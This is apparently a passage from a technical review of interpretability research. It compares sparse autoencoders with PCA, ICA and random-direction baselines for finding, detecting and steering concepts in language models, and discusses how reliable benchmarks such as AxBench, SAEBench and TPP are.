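Using an SAE to detect or steer a concept requires choosing one of its thousands of features to represent that concept. AxBench first used the feature whose existing description matched the concept. Choosing the feature that best separated labeled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods. Many of the detection failures therefore came from choosing the wrong feature when the SAE contained a good one. The steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157.

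*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation by distinguishing input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. Few features do both strongly. In Gemma 2, input features are more common in the early layers and output features in the later ones. One early feature responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Amplifying a later feature that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Labeled examples, like the interpretability scores of 2023, mostly identify features by what activates them, which is the wrong way to choose features for steering.

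Arad and colleagues proposed an output score that needs no labeled examples. They amplify a feature while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and check whether the tokens associated with the feature's decoder direction become likely. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score on the 9-billion-parameter model from the original benchmark's 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at those layers, and prompting had scored about 1.07.

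Not all of this gain came from the filter. When Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark without it, SAE features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so at layer 31 the rerun accounts for three quarters of the improvement. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge might explain the higher scores. Small differences between AxBench scores from separate runs are therefore weak evidence, and the original gap between SAEs and PCA was only 0.06. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, while the published baselines were scored on every concept. The filter predicts well which SAE features will steer the model, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no such feature.

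Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering by using labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag, such as "baseball", if the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. For each site, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, after removing rare tags and any features with very low output scores. On several sites, steering scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference.

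This does not necessarily contradict AxBench, where choosing features by label did not improve steering, because the two procedures choose different things. AxBench fixes a concept and takes its best feature, however poor. Jørgensen and Hansen search all the combinations and keep the best matches, so concepts that the SAE represents badly drop out. Their tags were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also did better on them. They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that labels can help find them, but not that SAEs can steer toward any concept a user wants.

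*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was consistently suboptimal. Features whose directions resembled that of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that the SAE had split one concept among several features and that using only the top-scoring ones leaves out part of the concept.

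Neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen reran PCA, so on AxBench PCA still has one candidate direction per concept, while an SAE has thousands. Some of the SAE's gain from labels may therefore come from having more directions to choose from. RAVEL is fairer in this respect because the same kind of classifier selected from all the directions of both methods. The SAE still had four times as many candidates as PCA there, and its lead came from leaving other attributes unchanged.

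## Later benchmarks: where the baselines were dropped, kept or refitted

RAVEL and AxBench compared SAEs with many other methods. Most SAE research after September 2023 had the narrower aim of building better SAEs, so it usually compared new SAEs with earlier ones. PCA stayed in one major benchmark. ICA received little attention until Liu and Han refitted it in June 2026.

### From neurons to other SAEs

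In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They aimed to show that these features are easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried several classic methods for learning overcomplete dictionaries, but chose an SAE for two reasons. An SAE can train on very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activations). They also worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer. The second reason doesn't apply to PCA or ICA, which compute each component's value with a single linear projection. But they also wanted more directions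 than neurons, which neither PCA nor ordinary ICA can provide.

In 2024 researchers scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and proposed many new variants. They usually compared variants by plotting how well each one reconstructs activations at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write that most work on improving SAEs mainly measures this trade-off. They think researchers relied on it because each of the other evaluations covered only one aspect of an SAE. They also point out that it can mislead, because an SAE with unlimited width could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct the data perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

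Liu and Han attribute ICA's neglect to standard software that often fails on language-model activations, and to a lack of tests of what ICA finds. PCA may have been left out because it uses every component on every token, which makes it hard to place on a chart of sparse methods.

### PCA in SAEBench

*SAEBench* scores SAEs on eight measures, including interpretability, detection of labeled concepts and a version of RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They included PCA in all their charts but did not evaluate ICA.

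They fitted PCA on 200 million activations and treated each component as if it were an SAE feature. If the columns of $V$ are the principal components and $\mu$ is the mean activation, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = V V^\top (x - \mu) + \mu = x,$$

because $V$ is a full set of orthogonal directions and $VV^\top$ is therefore the identity. PCA reconstructs perfectly because it discards nothing. A projection is almost never exactly zero, so L0 is close to the full dimension, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs in the benchmark have an L0 between about 20 and 1,000. PCA's win on reconstruction therefore says nothing about how well it would do with a similar number of active components.

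SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, scored well above principal components, MLP neurons and residual-stream axes on automated interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged which of 14 text sequences would activate it. These yes-or-no judgments suit features that are usually off better than components that are always somewhat active, which may explain part of the gap.

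SAEs also beat PCA at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a labeled concept such as a profession or a programming language. For each concept, the benchmark picks the $k$ features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on only those features. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but they don't say whether PCA was one of those baselines.

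They also applied some of the measures to a randomly initialized Pythia-1B. As Heap and colleagues would predict, interpretability scores were only slightly higher for SAEs on the trained model. Sparse probing separated the two much better, with SAEs on the random model doing about as well as or worse than single residual-stream coordinates. Some of this difference comes from the models themselves, since a classifier using the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

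### PCA with 64 coefficients

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares PCA and SAEs at similar budgets, which *SAEBench* does not do. One version of PCA uses the same 64 components for every token. An adaptive version picks the 64 largest coefficients separately for each token, which is the best that any 64 principal components can do on that token.

Both versions leave out the first principal component, because a few tokens have enormous activations that nearly all point the same way. This direction accounts for 78% of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing little else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The table therefore gives the unexplained share of the variance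 outside that component.

| Model | PCA, same 64 components | PCA, best 64 per token | SAE, 64 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The SAE left less variance unexplained than adaptive PCA in all nine models that Delisle and Tan tested, and about half as much in Gemma-2-2B. The budget slightly favors PCA, because all 64 of its coefficients go toward explaining the measured variance, while the SAE must use some of its features for the first component. The SAE, however, has the advantage of choosing from four times as many directions as the layer has dimensions. The result shows that SAEs encode activations more compactly, but not that their directions are more meaningful, because in the synthetic tests an SAE could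 reconstruct the data well and still miss most of the true features.

PCA also proved useful inside an SAE. Many different sets of features can add up to the dominant direction, because their components in other directions cancel out. In GPT-2, each training run produced a different set, and about 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no close match in another run. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

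### ICA refitted

The same enormous activations also cause problems for ICA. FastICA, the usual algorithm and the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, adjusts its rotation repeatedly until every component settles. Liu and Han found that outlier tokens slow convergence, and that a few components that keep oscillating can make the whole fit count as a failure.

They made three changes, and also ran the algorithm on a GPU:

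1. They divided each activation by its length before fitting, so that outlier tokens no longer dominate.
2. If the strict stopping rule failed, they accepted a fit in which 95% of the components had settled, and marked the others as unstable.
3. If that also failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

With a million activations per layer, ordinary FastICA met the strict rule in only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Dividing the activations by their length raised this to eight, and the looser rule added two more. The first gain is more impressive because the rule stayed the same. The fitted components were much further from Gaussian than SAE directions, which were further from Gaussian than random ones. This confirms that FastICA found non-Gaussian directions, as it is designed to, but not that the components are meaningful.

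Liu and Han then took 50 converged components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base and examined them by hand. An annotator studied high-scoring examples, proposed a label and wrote new prompts to test it. For one GPT-2 component labeled "gaming language", a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon scored 21.5, while one with the same structure about leaving before dinner scored 0.2.

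The annotators could label 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Only 54 were tied mainly to a particular word. The others included phrase patterns, topics and references to earlier text. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels on further prompts and found 121 supported and six partly supported.

These rates are high, but Liu and Han did not put SAE features, principal components or random directions through the same audit, so there is nothing to compare them with. The second expert saw the first label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The sample also left out components that had not converged. The audit shows that people can usually make sense of a well-fitted ICA component, but not whether SAE features would have done better.

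In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently beat PCA. Liu and Han split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative side, so the classifier had a similar number of features to choose from with either method. ICA's lead over PCA must therefore come mostly from the directions it found. ICA also had far fewer features than the SAEs, which makes its results against them more impressive. On Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries, so having fewer features was not an advantage in itself.

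The other comparison used targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether deleting features removes one concept and leaves related ones intact. The benchmark trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as news topics. It then deletes the $N$ features most relevant to one class and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others. ICA did better than public SAEs when $N$ was small or medium, but the SAEs matched or outperformed it when $N$ was large. Liu and Han point out that deleting a given number of components removes a much larger share of ICA's small set than of an SAE's features. They did not run PCA on this test.

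ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. Many ICA components had a moderately similar SAE direction, but some had none. In one sentence about a bank, SAE features mostly peaked on single tokens, while an ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer, not as a replacement for SAEs. By their account, Gemma Scope took between 4 and 16 billion training tokens per SAE and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Their ICA fits needed a million activations per layer. But standard ICA can return at most 2,304 components for Gemma 2 2B, and fewer in layers where the full fit failed. They also did not rerun the 2023 interpretability scores, so we don't know whether a better fit would have closed the gap in Pythia-70M.

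### How reliable the benchmark scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), published a month before Liu and Han's paper, advised researchers to stop using TPP. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed. With 50 features deleted, TPP averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 deleted, the scores were steadier but fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known features and ten deletions, TPP did not correlate with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

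Chanin's audit tested only SAEs, but it found that TPP was noisiest when few features were deleted, which is where ICA did best. This noise is a good reason to give ICA's lead on TPP little weight. Liu and Han cite the audit and treat TPP as one diagnostic among several.

Sparse probing held up better, and tracked the true features reasonably well on synthetic data. A variant with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure that Chanin tested. But with the standard version at $k = 1$, the scores of two single runs need to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The benchmark can therefore detect a large gap between ICA and PCA, but can't rank ICA against an SAE with nearly the same score.

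### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues brought back random directions as a baseline in a new form. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting one part to random values, in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random projections, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
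- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but only within the 0.8 cosine-similarity limit described earlier.

These baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs in the paper's headline figures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL editing. The probing gap is smaller than the difference Chanin considers reliable for single runs.

The random directions of 2023 were a much weaker baseline because they were not trained. The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the closest matches on interpretability and editing, can learn a great deal. If $r$ is a random starting direction and $t$ is any useful direction at right angles to it, the vector $0.8r + 0.6t$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $t$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

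Freezing the decoder or encoder completely reduced performance more. On RAVEL, the frozen-decoder baseline scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen-encoder baseline 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. At an L0 of 160, the two frozen baselines explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE of the same type. The frozen-decoder baseline matched the trained SAE on probing in one setting, where both scored 0.70, but probing uses only the encoder's output, and this baseline's encoder is fully trained.

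The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent to the 2023 baseline, since it reads activations along random directions and learns only an activation threshold for each. It scored 0.65 on probing, about the same as Karvonen and colleagues report for single residual-stream coordinates at that layer. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. This agrees with Cunningham's July 2023 finding that a threshold does little to make random directions interpretable.

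Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a verdict on SAEs. The results show that a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, since an SAE whose decoder is kept close to its random starting values can score nearly as high. They did not include PCA or ICA in these tests.
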